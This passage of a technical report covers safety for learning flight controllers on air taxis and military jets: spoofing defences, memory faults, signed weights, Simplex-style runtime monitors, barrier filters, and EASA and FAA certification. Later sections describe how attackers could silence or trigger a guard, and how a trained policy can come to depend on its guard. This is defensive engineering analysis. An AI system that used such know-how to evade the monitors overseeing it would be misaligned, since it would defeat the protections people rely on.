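| Compare the satellite position with a frozen copy of the network | Reaches 6 m after 5 minutes | Less than 6 m |
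| Limit learning to 0.5 cm per second | Reaches 6 m after about 6 minutes | At most 9 m |
| Stop learning whenever the two positions differ by more than 3 m | Reaches 6 m after about 11 minutes | About 17 m, if the drift is 1 cm per second |

Stopping the learning when sensors disagree is, by itself, the weakest of the three rules. Normal noise already exceeds 3 metres in 13% of readings, and a 1-metre disagreement raises this only to 18%, so most of the false data still gets through. The rule works well against sudden jumps.

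The frozen copy does best because no false signal can change it. It is still affected by the camera's faults, such as fog on the lens, so a different kind of sensor would be better. Ghazanfari and colleagues list inertial sensors, lidar, radar and cameras as backups for satellite positioning. Each is an independent check only as long as it does not learn from the satellite signal.

All three protections also obstruct useful learning. If a hard landing knocks the camera out of line and shifts its estimate by 8 metres, the resulting disagreement looks the same to the software as a spoofing attack. With the limit of 0.5 centimetres a second, the network would need almost half an hour to correct itself, and under the 3-metre rule it would hardly learn at all. A disagreement between two sensors doesn't show which one is wrong, so a designer who wants the aircraft to learn in such cases needs a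 third sensor.

### How much one flipped bit can change

Memory faults can corrupt the stored parameters even when every sensor works. The harm from a flipped bit depends on the bit's position in the number.

Suppose the computer stores the parameter 0.5 in 16 bits, with one bit for the sign, four for the whole-number part and eleven for the fraction. If the last fraction bit flips, the value becomes 0.5005, and the network's output barely changes. If the highest whole-number bit flips, it becomes 8.5. In a format with ten whole-number bits and five fraction bits, the same fault would produce 512.5.

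Wan, Anwar and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing and Improving Fault Tolerance of Learning-Based Navigation Systems*, studied such faults in a simulated drone that steered through buildings by camera, measuring how far it flew before it hit something. As expected from the example, the format with only four whole-number bits tolerated errors best. Errors in the camera image did little harm because they affected a single frame and neighbouring pixels carried much of the same information. Errors in the parameters did more harm because the network reuses each parameter. The last layer was the most vulnerable because it chooses the drone's action directly and no later layer can mask the error.

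These results suggest a way to limit the damage from corrupted values. After training, engineers record the range of values in each layer and add a margin of 10%. In flight, the computer skips any calculation that uses a value outside that range. In the simulations, this increased the distance flown by 39% and added less than 3% to the computing time. The check would catch a parameter that jumped from 0.5 to 8.5, but not one that changed from 0.25 to 0.75. It could also miss changes made by an attacker who knew the ranges and stayed inside them.

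Wan and colleagues also injected errors while the drone was still adjusting the last two layers of its network, and later errors did more damage. In a simpler navigation task on a grid, the network usually recovered from a brief fault if training went on long enough, but a bit stuck permanently at 1 could prevent it from learning the task. Their remedy detects a sudden drop in reward and then makes the program try more random actions until it has relearned. That is reasonable in a simulator, but an air taxi flying between buildings can't do it safely.

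### Error-correcting memory and training with errors

Error-correcting memory stores check bits with the data. A common design adds 8 check bits to every 64 bits of data and can repair any single-bit error in the group. This is usually enough for occasional radiation damage, because two errors rarely fall in the same group.

Memory errors become much more common when a designer lowers the chip's voltage to save energy. In *BERRY*, Wan, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in a simulated 27-gram drone. At a lower voltage the chip produces less heat, so the drone can carry a lighter heat sink and is more agile, but some memory cells give wrong values every time the computer reads them. Repeating the calculation doesn't help, because the same cells fail again.

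Their network occupies 1.1 megabytes, or about 9 million bits, which the standard design divides into roughly 137,000 groups. The design can repair only one wrong bit per group. If 0.01% of the bits are wrong and the errors fall at random, only three or four groups would have more errors than it can repair. If 1% are wrong, about one group in six would.

Wan and colleagues therefore trained the network to tolerate errors. At every training step, the program calculates one correction with the intact parameters and another with randomly flipped bits, and applies both. Training thus favours parameters that work in either case. The table gives the share of simulated flights that reached their destination without a collision:

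| Wrong bits | Ordinary training | Training with bit errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 88.8% |
| 0.01% | 84.0% | 88.6% |
| 0.1% | 69.2% | 84.4% |
| 1% | 33% | 74.8% |

Each figure for a faulty memory is an average over 500 different error patterns, so the benefit is unlikely to be due to chance. The drone used up to 15.6% less energy per flight at low voltage. That saving may be worthwhile for a tiny drone whose heat sink makes up a noticeable part of its weight. An air taxi would save almost nothing and would do better to run its chips at normal voltage with error-correcting memory. Even the undamaged network failed on more than one flight in ten, which is far too often for any aircraft with passengers.

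Training with random errors does not prepare a network for an attacker who picks the most harmful bits to change. Error-correcting memory doesn't stop an attacker who can write to it, because it calculates new check bits for whatever they write.

### Signing the network's parameters

The manufacturer can sign the parameter file so that the aircraft can detect deliberate changes. A program first reduces the file to a short code, called a hash, which changes if even one bit of the file changes. The manufacturer signs the hash with a secret key, and the aircraft checks the signature with the matching public key. An attacker who alters the file can calculate a new hash but can't sign it without the secret key.

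In their survey, Ghazanfari and colleagues list signed content with version numbers as a defence for electronic flight bags, the tablets on which pilots keep charts and performance data. The same method works for a neural network, which is also stored as a file. The version number is needed because an old network with a known flaw still has a valid signature, so an attacker could reinstall it on an aircraft that accepted any signed file. The survey also recommends returning quickly to an earlier version when an update goes wrong, so the designer has to decide which old versions the aircraft may still accept.

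Secure boot applies the same check when the computer starts. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next program before running it, each program verifies the one after it, and the last verifies the network. The parameters can still change in working memory during the flight, so the computer can recalculate their hash every few seconds and reload a clean copy if the hash has changed.

Partitioning limits which programs can make such changes. The computer gives each program its own memory and its own share of processing time, so a fault in a passenger display or a maintenance program can't overwrite the network or delay its output. Ghazanfari and colleagues recommend this kind of separation between the tablet and the flight systems, and within the flight systems.

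A signature proves only who approved the file. If someone poisoned the training data to plant a backdoor, the manufacturer will unknowingly sign the compromised network, and it will pass every check on the aircraft.

In-flight learning is also hard to combine with signing, because the first update changes the network's hash. A designer can sign most of the network and let only a small, separate set of weights change. Neural-Fly already separates its weights this way. The computer can check the fixed part against its signature and keep the adjustable weights within set limits. After landing, it can erase the adjustable weights, as the Citation team did after every trial, or send them to engineers who test them before signing a new version.

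## Guarding a learned controller with a monitor and a trusted backup

Signatures, error-correcting memory and limits on adjustable weights protect what is inside a learned component. Runtime assurance instead limits what the component's output can do to the aircraft, since the component may be wrong. The same safeguard can therefore protect against errors caused by a gap in the training data, a corrupted parameter or a network that is still learning.

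Technology Innovation Institute's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024) traces the term "runtime assurance" to 1999 and credits the computer scientist Lui Sha with a 2001 framework that uses simplicity to control complexity. In this design, known as Simplex, an untrusted controller flies the aircraft in normal conditions. A trusted backup does less but is simple enough for engineers to analyse completely. On an air taxi, the backup might only stop and hover. A monitor checks the aircraft's state many times a second and selects which controller is in control.

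The monitor must check whether the aircraft can stay safe, as well as whether it is safe now. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, give the example of an aircraft that is still at the minimum distance from its leader but closing too fast to avoid a collision. The monitor therefore needs to check the aircraft's state against the safe set, which in a Simplex design contains every state from which the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. The switching rule hands control to the backup while the aircraft is still inside that set.

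Engineers must then prove that the backup works from every state in the set, and that no command from the untrusted controller can take the aircraft out of the set between checks. Neither proof depends on the network's parameters, so both remain valid while the network learns. ASTM's industry standard for runtime assurance (2021) includes neural adaptive flight control as a worked example.

### When an air taxi must start to brake

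An example with invented numbers shows how a designer could set the switching point. An air taxi flies at 20 metres per second towards an obstacle. Its backup controller brakes at 3 metres per second squared after a delay of 0.5 seconds. The measured distance to the obstacle may be wrong by 5 metres, and the monitor checks it every 0.1 seconds.

| Allowance | Distance |
|---|---|
| Travel before the brakes act | 20 × 0.5 = 10 m |
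| Braking to a stop | 20² ÷ (2 × 3) = 66.7 m |
| Error in the measured range | 5 m |
| Travel until the next check | 20 × 0.1 = 2 m |
| Total | 83.7 m |

The monitor must therefore switch when the range falls to about 84 metres. At half the speed, the same sum gives only 28 metres.

Now suppose the range reading is 15 metres too long, because of a fault or a false signal. The monitor switches when it reads 84 metres, but the obstacle is only 69 metres away. The taxi covers 10 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 59 metres for a stop that takes 67. It hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second, or 7.7 if the checks fall at the worst moments. The backup and the switching rule both worked as the engineers had proved they would, but the proof assumed a range error of at most 5 metres, so the guarantee held only when the monitor's input was that accurate.

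The designer also needs a rule for giving control back. If the monitor used the same distances for taking control and returning it, it would return control when the taxi had slowed to about 3 metres per second, some 9 metres from the obstacle. The learned controller could then speed up again, and the taxi would creep forward in jerks. Hobbs and colleagues call a design latched if the backup keeps control until the aircraft meets a separate condition, which here might be a complete stop and a clear new route.

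### Changing a command as little as possible

Switching discards the learned controller's command completely. A filter instead makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. The usual method needs a control barrier function h, a formula that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter accepts a command only if

h′ + α(h) ≥ 0

where h′ is the rate at which h would change under that command, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all, so the aircraft cannot cross. Among the commands that meet this condition, the filter chooses the one closest to the command that the learned controller wanted.

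For the air taxi, let d be the measured distance, v the speed and u the commanded acceleration. Leaving out the delay and the time between checks, a suitable function is

h = d − 5 − v²/6

Since d shrinks at the rate v, h′ is −v − vu/3. If α(h) is a constant α times h, the condition becomes

u ≤ −3 + 3αh/v

The table gives the least braking that the filter would demand if the taxi were flying at 20 metres per second at each distance.

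| Distance to obstacle | α = 0.2 per second | α = 1 per second |
|---|---|---|
| 172 m | None | None |
| 92 m | 2.4 m/s² | None |
| 82 m | 2.7 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| 72 m | 3 m/s² | 3 m/s² |

With the smaller α, the taxi starts to slow gently at 172 metres. With the larger α, it can hold its speed until 92 metres but must then brake harder. Passengers would probably prefer the smaller α, although it interferes with the learned controller much more often. Neither setting protects against a false range reading. If the reading is 15 metres too long, the condition still allows the taxi to hit the obstacle at up to 7.7 metres per second.

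There may also be no command that satisfies all of a filter's conditions. *TRUST-UP* (Deng, Lyu and colleagues, 2024) studies a drone that uses a learned policy to follow another drone. The pursuing drone has to keep its target within sensor range, stay well away from people and obstacles, and respect a limit on thrust. These demands can conflict if the target flies close to a crowd. Deng and colleagues let the thrust limit rise in an emergency and add a switch that uses the filter only when the policy's command is unsafe. They prove that a safe command exists under their assumptions and support the design with simulations. One assumption is that each pursuing drone has synchronised estimates of the positions of the relevant aircraft and obstacles, which would be hard to ensure over a city.

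### A guard for vertical landing

*Synergistic Perception and Control Simplex for Verifiable Safe Vertical Landing* (Bansal, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applies Simplex to an air taxi descending onto a pad. Neural networks would normally detect obstacles, but here the trusted layer also detects them, using a downward-facing lidar and a conventional algorithm that finds sharp changes of slope between neighbouring laser returns. If the trusted layer finds something in the landing path that the networks missed, the taxi stops and hovers.

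Engineers can state exactly what this algorithm will always detect, which they cannot do for a neural network. The simplified guarantee applies only to obstacles large enough to catch two neighbouring beams. If the beams are one degree apart, it covers a one-metre-wide object up to 29 metres away. It covers a cable two centimetres thick only at less than 60 centimetres, which is far too late to stop.

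The safe descent speed depends on this range and on how hard the taxi can brake. Bansal and colleagues estimated worst-case braking of 1.34 metres per second squared, with strong wind, a full load and two failed engines. Assuming this on every flight would make landings slow, so they used an L1 adaptive controller, the fast-adapting design discussed earlier, to estimate the braking currently available. The guard uses the lowest recent estimate. In a simulated 3-metre-per-second wind, the estimate averaged 4.25 metres per second squared, and a landing from 100 metres took 34% less time. The taxi stopped short of an obstacle in its path and landed normally when the obstacle was to one side.

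The extra speed is safe only while braking remains available. With a detection range of 29 metres and no computing delay, braking of 4.25 metres per second squared permits a descent at 15.6 metres per second. If a gust and failing engines then cut the braking to 1.34, the taxi would need 91 metres to stop. Bansal and colleagues acknowledge this danger but argue that a collision would require several precise conditions at once. They may be right, but none of their four scenarios included a sudden loss of braking.

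They also left the neural network out of the simulation and treated every obstacle as one it had missed. The results are good evidence for the stopping manoeuvre but do not show how often the guard would interrupt a working network.

### A hazard analysis of three guards

Hobbs and colleagues looked for weaknesses in an unbuilt system by analysing a hypothetical flight test. In the test, a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flies a jet into formation behind a crewed leader. A barrier filter keeps the jets apart and inside the test range. A separate monitor checks limits such as airspeed and roll rate, and a safety pilot can take over at any time. The team considered what would happen if a signal between these parts were missing, came at the wrong time or in the wrong situation, or lasted too long or too short a time.

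Many of the resulting requirements concern how the guards work together. The filter's avoidance manoeuvres must stay within the other monitor's limits. Otherwise a hard turn away from the leader could trip that monitor, which would disconnect the filter mid-turn. The crew must also check that the aircraft starts far enough from the leader and the range boundary, because a filter may not be able to rescue an aircraft that starts outside the safe set.

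All the values in a position report must also come from the same instant. For a jet flying at 200 metres per second, a mismatch of a tenth of a second causes a position error of 20 metres. A proof about the barrier condition would not reveal such errors, so this kind of analysis is worth doing as well. It cannot show how often the errors would happen, and it assumes that nobody is trying to interfere with the flight.

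### Deliberately defective networks

The Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested guards on networks that made real mistakes. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes one such guard for an aircraft that steers itself along a runway or taxiway. The experimental system uses TaxiNet, a neural network that processes camera images. According to *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (2023), the network has 24 layers and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error.

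The guard can estimate the distance in three other ways: adding up velocities from the satellite receiver, finding the painted line with conventional image processing, and adding up accelerations from the inertial sensors. It uses the estimate with the highest confidence to predict where the aircraft is going, then allows normal speed, slows the aircraft or stops it. Slowing shortens the stopping distance and gives both the network and the guard time to improve their estimates, so the aircraft makes fewer needless stops on the runway.

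The engineers trained one network only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon. They ran another, trained only on afternoon images, at noon. In both demonstrations the guard intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins Aerospace also presents runs like these as videos. The networks' defects were realistic, but example runs cannot establish a failure rate.

The same group later guarded a Boeing network that plans routes around other aircraft. Cofer describes the arrangement in *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023). The network and a conventional planner each propose a route, and the guard predicts how close each route would come to the other aircraft and selects one. The demonstrations included a deliberately defective network and a moving weather cell. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites a September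 2022 conference paper on a flight test of this kind of system.

The engineers also used a verifier to examine the network itself and found that the aircraft would not turn away from an oncoming intruder at a set minimum distance. Verification complements the guard here, because engineers who know about such a flaw can check that the guard takes over before the flaw causes harm.

### The X-62A

The best-known recent flights used the X-62A, a heavily modified F-16 belonging to the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports 12 test flights under AI control in December 2022. According to The Air Current, a system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. Hobbs and colleagues explain that when the aircraft exceeds a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller and gives control to the safety pilot, and the aircraft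 then flies like an ordinary F-16.

In May 2024, the X-62A flew parts of a dogfight against a simulated threat with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall on board. Neither he nor the safety pilot touched the controls, according to the Air Force Test Center's *AF Secretary Kendall experiences VISTA of future flight test at Edwards*. DefenseScoop's *X-62* reports 27 autonomous intercepts in eight flights during a 2026 campaign. In those tests, the AI also locked onto the target, a task people had done in 2024, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

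These flights show that AI can manoeuvre a full-size jet within firm limits. They are weaker evidence about the guard, because an intercept completed without triggering the guard does not test it. The final backup is also a trained pilot, whom a pilotless air taxi would not have. ADBR, an Australian defence publication, quotes the programme as saying that it found some differences between flight and simulation. Such differences matter for any guard whose safe set comes from a model of the aircraft.

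Engineers have also flight-tested guards without claiming that the guarded controller was a learned one. Ancel (2024) describes NASA drone tests of a guard that runs independently of an autopilot whose safety nobody has assured. Shield AI (2025) says it first flew its ground-collision guard on a Cessna 170 in June 2025. The guard is part of a system meant to sit between the company's AI pilot and the flight controls.

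### False alarms and late switches

A monitor that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If one reading in a thousand wrongly indicates danger and a single such reading triggers the backup, the aircraft will brake unnecessarily about 36 times an hour. Requiring three such readings in a row would delay the switch by 0.2 seconds, which adds 4 metres to the switching distance in the braking example. If the errors are independent, false alarms would then fall to about one in 28,000 hours. The improvement would be smaller if the errors are not independent, as may be the case for satellite errors near tall buildings.

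Hobbs and colleagues recommend that designers set acceptable rates for both false alarms and missed dangers, since no guard avoids both completely. Bosworth gives two aims for NASA's automatic ground-collision avoidance, to avoid collisions and not to impede the pilot. The second aim also applies to guarding a learned controller, because a guard that constantly interrupts the controller removes most of the reason for using it.

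Trying to avoid false alarms can make the guard switch too late. If the air taxi waited an extra second before braking, as Uber's test car did in Tempe, it would hit the obstacle at about 9 metres per second even with a perfect range reading. The designer can allow for the wait by increasing the switching distance to 104 metres. It is often better to slow down while the monitor confirms the danger, as the taxiing guard did. This shortens the stopping distance if the danger is real and does little harm if the alarm is false.

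### A backup that cannot fly a damaged aircraft

The safe set normally describes a healthy aircraft. If damage halves the air taxi's braking and the monitor still switches at 84 metres, the taxi will hit the obstacle at about 13 metres per second, nearly twice as fast as it did with the false range. Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University, describing its research on air-taxi safety, says that control actions that work in normal conditions may not meet the safety limits of a degraded aircraft.

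This objection is serious because coping with unexpected damage is the main reason for learning in flight. After a rotor breaks, the learning controller may adapt while the monitor still relies on the old safe set. The monitor could then cause an accident by handing the aircraft to a backup that has not adapted.

One response is to use an adaptive backup. In L1Simplex, which Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha published in 2013, an L1 adaptive controller takes over from the untrusted one. Bansal and colleagues use the same idea in their trusted layer. Such a backup can compensate for moderate damage, but it cannot restore lost thrust. Because it adapts, it also makes the trusted part of the system sensitive to delays and reliant on accurate sensors. Bansal and colleagues did not test the switch between the two controllers because they considered switching well established.

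The monitor also has to revise the safe set after damage. With half its normal braking, the air taxi should switch to the backup 150 metres from an obstacle. If its sensors cannot detect obstacles at that distance, it should fly more slowly. Revising the safe set protects the aircraft only if the estimate of its remaining braking is correct and available before it reaches the next obstacle.

### Sensors that the guard shares with the network

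A guard gives little protection against a false signal that reaches both it and the learned controller. In the taxiing design, one of the three estimates comes from the camera images, and the guard uses it to correct the satellite estimate. The inertial estimate starts from whichever of the others is best. A misleading line on the ground could therefore cause both the network and the image-processing monitor to err, and the error could spread to the other two estimates. In the collision-avoidance design, the intruder's position comes from its own radio broadcast. If the broadcast is false, the network and the backup planner may both avoid the wrong place, and the guard may accept either route.

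The lidar in the landing design is better in this respect because it measures obstacles directly and the guard's algorithm doesn't depend on the network. But Bansal and colleagues exclude objects with extremely absorbent or transparent surfaces, and an attacker could use such an object. Adding a radar that measures range differently would help, and the monitor could use the shorter of the two ranges. In the braking example, a lidar reading 15 metres too long would then do no harm as long as the radar was accurate.

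### A policy that comes to rely on its guard

Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers can also run the guard during training, so that the policy explores without unsafe behaviour. However, the policy can then learn to rely on the guard. Suppose it loses 2 points for delay if it slows down early, but only 1 if it holds its speed until the guard brakes. Training with the guard then always favours holding speed, even though doing so without the guard would end in a collision and a 1,000-point penalty.

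The policy then needs the guard on every flight. Suppose the guard fails once in 10,000 interventions. If it has to intervene on one flight in a thousand, its failures cause a collision on one flight in ten million. If it has to intervene on every flight, the collision rate rises to one flight in 10,000.

A designer can prevent this by penalising the policy more than 1 extra point for each intervention, or by removing the guard for part of the simulated training so that the training includes collisions. The flight test that Hobbs and colleagues analysed would include one network trained with the filter and another trained without it. Counting interventions on the first would show whether the problem is serious in practice. Operators should keep counting in service, particularly if the policy learns in flight, because a rise in interventions could reveal a new dependence on the guard before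 the guard fails.

### Attacks that silence the guard or force a switch

An attacker can try to keep the monitor from switching to the backup, as with the false range in the braking example, or make it switch when nothing is wrong. Protecting against one of these attacks can weaken protection against the other. The table assumes that each sensor reports either danger or no danger and the attacker has to deceive each one separately.

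| Switching rule | Sensors to deceive to prevent a switch | Sensors to deceive to force a switch |
|---|---|---|
| Either of two reports danger | 2 | 1 |
| Both of two report danger | 1 | 2 |
| At least two of three report danger | 2 | 2 |

Using the shorter of two ranges, as in the first row, protects well against a hidden obstacle, but it lets an attacker stop the aircraft with a single false reading.

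A forced switch can be dangerous because the backup is simple and predictable. In the landing design, if an obstacle stays in the path and the network keeps missing it, the taxi hovers until a person intervenes. An attacker who flew a tethered balloon above a landing pad, or sent false lidar returns, might hold a taxi there while its battery ran down. If many taxis used the same backup, the attacker could close the landing site to all of them.

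The backup therefore needs another place to land. After a fixed time, it could climb and fly to another pad, provided the aircraft always keeps enough energy in reserve. Bosworth describes NASA work on coordinated monitors that combines ground-collision avoidance, a boundary monitor and a forced-landing system, with rules for when safety takes priority over the mission and when protecting people takes priority over saving the aircraft. But each added response makes the trusted part larger, and Cofer notes that defining monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network itself could be a problem.

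The guard's software needs the same signatures and separate memory as the network, because an attacker who can rewrite the switching rule doesn't need to spoof a sensor. The Technology Innovation Institute proposes securing the runtime-assurance layer itself for this reason.

An attacker might also cause harm that the guard was not designed to prevent, without tampering with the guard itself. A guard that checks only for collisions will let a deceived network fly the aircraft in circles until the battery is almost empty. To prevent this, the designer has to include energy in the safe set, so that the backup takes over while the aircraft can still reach a free landing pad.

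## What regulators and manufacturers allow on board

An aircraft with a guarded network still needs approval from EASA in Europe or the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States before it can carry paying passengers. These regulators' documents are good evidence of what a manufacturer can hope to get approved but weaker evidence of what is safe, since a regulator may exclude a technique simply because nobody has agreed how to test it.

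### Why conventional certification does not fit a network

Conventional certification depends on traceability. Engineers write a requirement, such as "below 150 metres, climb if the runway is not in sight", and a programmer turns it into code. An auditor can trace each line of code to a requirement and each requirement to a test. Engineers must also show what the software does when equipment fails or a sensor gives poor data, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*.

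Engineers check their tests by measuring structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. For the requirement above, the tests must include cases in which the aircraft climbs and cases in which it does not. Code that no test runs is suspicious because it may do something the requirements don't call for.

Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain why both methods fail for a neural network in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. People can't interpret a network's individual parameters, so they can't trace each one to a requirement. In an ACAS Xu network, for example, no single parameter makes the aircraft turn right when an intruder approaches from the left. Coverage doesn't help either, because every input exercises all the network's units to some degree. A single photograph of a dry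 runway can give 100% coverage, even though the network may still fail on a snowy runway.

A machine-checked proof can partly restore the link between a network and its requirements by showing that the network as a whole meets a requirement, but only where engineers can state that requirement in numbers.

### Learning assurance

EASA's alternative is learning assurance, which shifts much of the scrutiny from the code to the data and the training. The developer must show, with adequate confidence, that it has found and corrected the errors in the learning process. It must also show that the component performs as required, copes with inputs it has not seen and tolerates disturbances. For a network that finds runways, the work would go roughly as follows:

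1. Engineers define the operational design domain, the conditions the network has to handle. They might specify the range of heights, sun angles, weather and runway markings.
2. They collect images that cover this domain, check the labels, and keep the test images separate from the training images.
3. They train the network and record how they did it, so that an auditor can trace the finished version back to the raw data.
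4. They test it on the separate images, check its response to small disturbances, and calculate a generalisation bound, a limit on how much worse it could perform on images it has never seen.
5. They convert it to run on the aircraft's computer and show that the conversion has not degraded it.
6. They record data in service, both to monitor safety and to help investigators after an accident.

EASA accepts that developers may not always be able to explain a network well enough to meet every objective. When they can't, it expects them to reduce the remaining risk by other means. A monitor with a trusted backup is an obvious candidate.

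The assurance level, a letter based on the worst effect a failure could have, determines how much evidence the developer needs. The table combines the limits in Issue 02 of EASA's concept paper with the failure rates that regulators usually apply to large airliners. Supervised learning uses labelled examples, and unsupervised learning uses unlabelled ones. The last column, calculated for this report, gives the number of independent, error-free tests that would support each rate with 95% confidence, assuming one safety-relevant decision per flight hour.

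| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Learning that EASA will initially accept | Error-free tests needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | None | 3 billion |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | None | 30 million |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | Supervised | 300,000 |
| D | Minor | 1 in 1,000 | Supervised and unsupervised | 3,000 |

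EASA attributes the limit at level C to a lack of operating experience and of agreed methods for the higher levels. Judging by the last column, better methods will have to involve more than testing. A developer might assemble 300,000 independent runway approaches, but not three billion, and successive images from one approach do not count as independent.

### In-flight learning in EASA's documents

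Issue 02, published in March 2024, applies to models "'frozen' at the time of approval, but not online learning processes". It covers EASA's Level 1, in which the system assists a person, and Level 2, in which it can act by itself while a person watches and can override it at any time. It leaves out Level 3, in which the system has full authority to make and carry out decisions. An air taxi with no pilot would probably belong to Level 3, so Issue 02 would not cover its main decisions even if every network on board were frozen.

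The concept paper is guidance, not law, but EASA can make such guidance binding on a particular project. EASA's *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022) is a special condition, an extra requirement for a design that the normal rules do not fully cover. EASA issued it after an applicant proposed putting a neural network into an aircraft system. It requires the applicant to meet every applicable objective in the first version of the concept paper. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected the first formal approvals by the end of 2025, but EASA's paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities does not mention any (EASA, 2026).

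Binding rules are on the way. In November 2025 EASA published a proposal, NPA 2025-07, which it describes as a response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning. The drone-regulation website 120mAGL, in *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, summarises the scope clause as applying to Levels 1 and 2 and excluding both "online learning systems" and systems whose failure could be catastrophic.

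The AI Act does not rule out continued learning. Under its article on robustness, developers of systems that keep learning in service must prevent biased outputs from corrupting later inputs. EASA's proposed scope for aviation is therefore narrower than the Act seems to require, at least for now.

The proposal was not yet law in September 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that comments closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* (Waller) schedules the consolidation of guidance and the rulemaking for 2024 to 2027.

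Proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper, published on 3 June 2026, adds reinforcement learning and Level 3. Adding reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean allowing systems to learn in flight, because developers normally freeze a reinforcement-learning policy before installing it. In announcing the draft, EASA did not mention in-flight learning but said the new applications could include flights with the human user absent. EASA still called the issue "proposed" in its September conference paper.

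*When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a personal blog post on the draft's opening chapters, describes two ideas that could matter for guarded networks. At Level 3, an independent system could take over the oversight a person would otherwise provide. A component shown to make flying safer overall could also have its assurance level lowered by one, but never where a failure would be catastrophic. If the post is right, EASA is starting to consider the accidents a learned component might prevent as well as those it might cause.

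The boundary between learning and adaptive control remains unclear. An adaptive controller with a written update rule is ordinary code that an auditor can trace line by line, but it is hard to show that the controller stays stable. The controller in the Citation II trials had no neural network, yet it learned a model of the aircraft in flight, so a regulator could reasonably classify it as either learning or adaptive control. EASA says it will define a boundary between each AI technique and the rule-based algorithms it already certifies.

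### The FAA's case-by-case approach

The FAA published a roadmap for AI safety in 2024. As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe it, the roadmap distinguishes "learned" AI, which does not change after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to change in operation. The first approvals will be for learned AI. The FAA also wants developers to start with less critical functions and gain experience on experimental aircraft, drones and cargo flights. It has not yet set detailed certification rules for AI.

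The FAA agrees with each applicant on what evidence is needed, in a document called an issue paper. Collins Aerospace used this process for a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, replacing a calculation that needs much more computing power. Collins chose a level D function, so a bad suggestion would do little harm, and the pilot could ignore it. The company gave the FAA a description of the network, its operating conditions, its training data and its test results, and the two sides agreed how that evidence could satisfy the existing rules.

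This is a precedent for a fixed network, but it offers little guidance on networks that control an aircraft, because the agreement relies on the pilot to judge each suggestion.

EASA concentrates on how developers build the component, while the FAA wants more evidence about the finished product. Bezzecchi and colleagues list the properties that the FAA has discussed with industry, including expected error, statistical confidence, behaviour outside the intended conditions, and sensitivity, meaning how much the output changes when an input changes slightly. Sensitivity is relevant to adversarial inputs only if engineers look for the worst change rather than the average one.

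In-flight learning is difficult under either approach because a developer cannot check the labels on data that the aircraft has yet to collect, and the network changes slightly during flight after passing its tests. The FAA's focus on the finished product might suit a bounded form of learning better. If a developer could prove a property for every parameter value that the updates can reach, as in the earlier two-unit example, the whole range of values could count as the product.

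Nothing newer from the United States seems to have changed this position. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a 2021–2024 research project, evaluates verification methods and notes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. The report does not set rules. Ryan (2026), in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, describes a June agreement to align the two agencies' approvals of advanced aircraft and speed up the introduction of automated flight decks, but does not mention learning systems.

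### Two industry standards

Regulators often accept industry standards as a way to meet their rules. The most important one for trained networks is still a draft. SAE International and EUROCAE, which write aerospace standards in the United States and Europe, are developing it jointly as ARP6983 and ED-324. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying aviation products that contain AI.

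*ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from SAE International and EUROCAE on the draft, limits the first issue to "non-adaptive ML in supervised mode", up to level C, for aircraft with or without crew. The committee presents the ban on online learning as a way to limit risk. One slide treats an installed model as software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified, which makes sense only if the model does not change.

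After its first ballot, the committee had about 1,800 comments to deal with and aimed to publish in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists a target of 31 December 2026. It also lists June 2027 for a report on reinforcement learning, which the committee intends to cover in a second issue of the standard. The delay matters because EASA wants the standard in time to support its rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee has not yet agreed on levels A and B.

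ASTM published the other standard, F3269, in 2017 for unmanned aircraft and broadened it in 2021 to aircraft systems generally. It covers runtime assurance, meaning the monitor and backup around a complex function, and does not prescribe how the developer should build the function itself. The function may even learn in flight, as in the standard's worked example of neural adaptive control. But a developer who follows the standard still needs an authority to accept the result.

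Suppose a network sets an air taxi's speed, and a wrong speed could cause a collision. By itself, the network would need assurance level A, so EASA would not accept it. It might become acceptable if engineers added an independent guard and verified the guard to level A. If the guard works, the worst the network can do is cause needless stops, so the network might need only level C or D.

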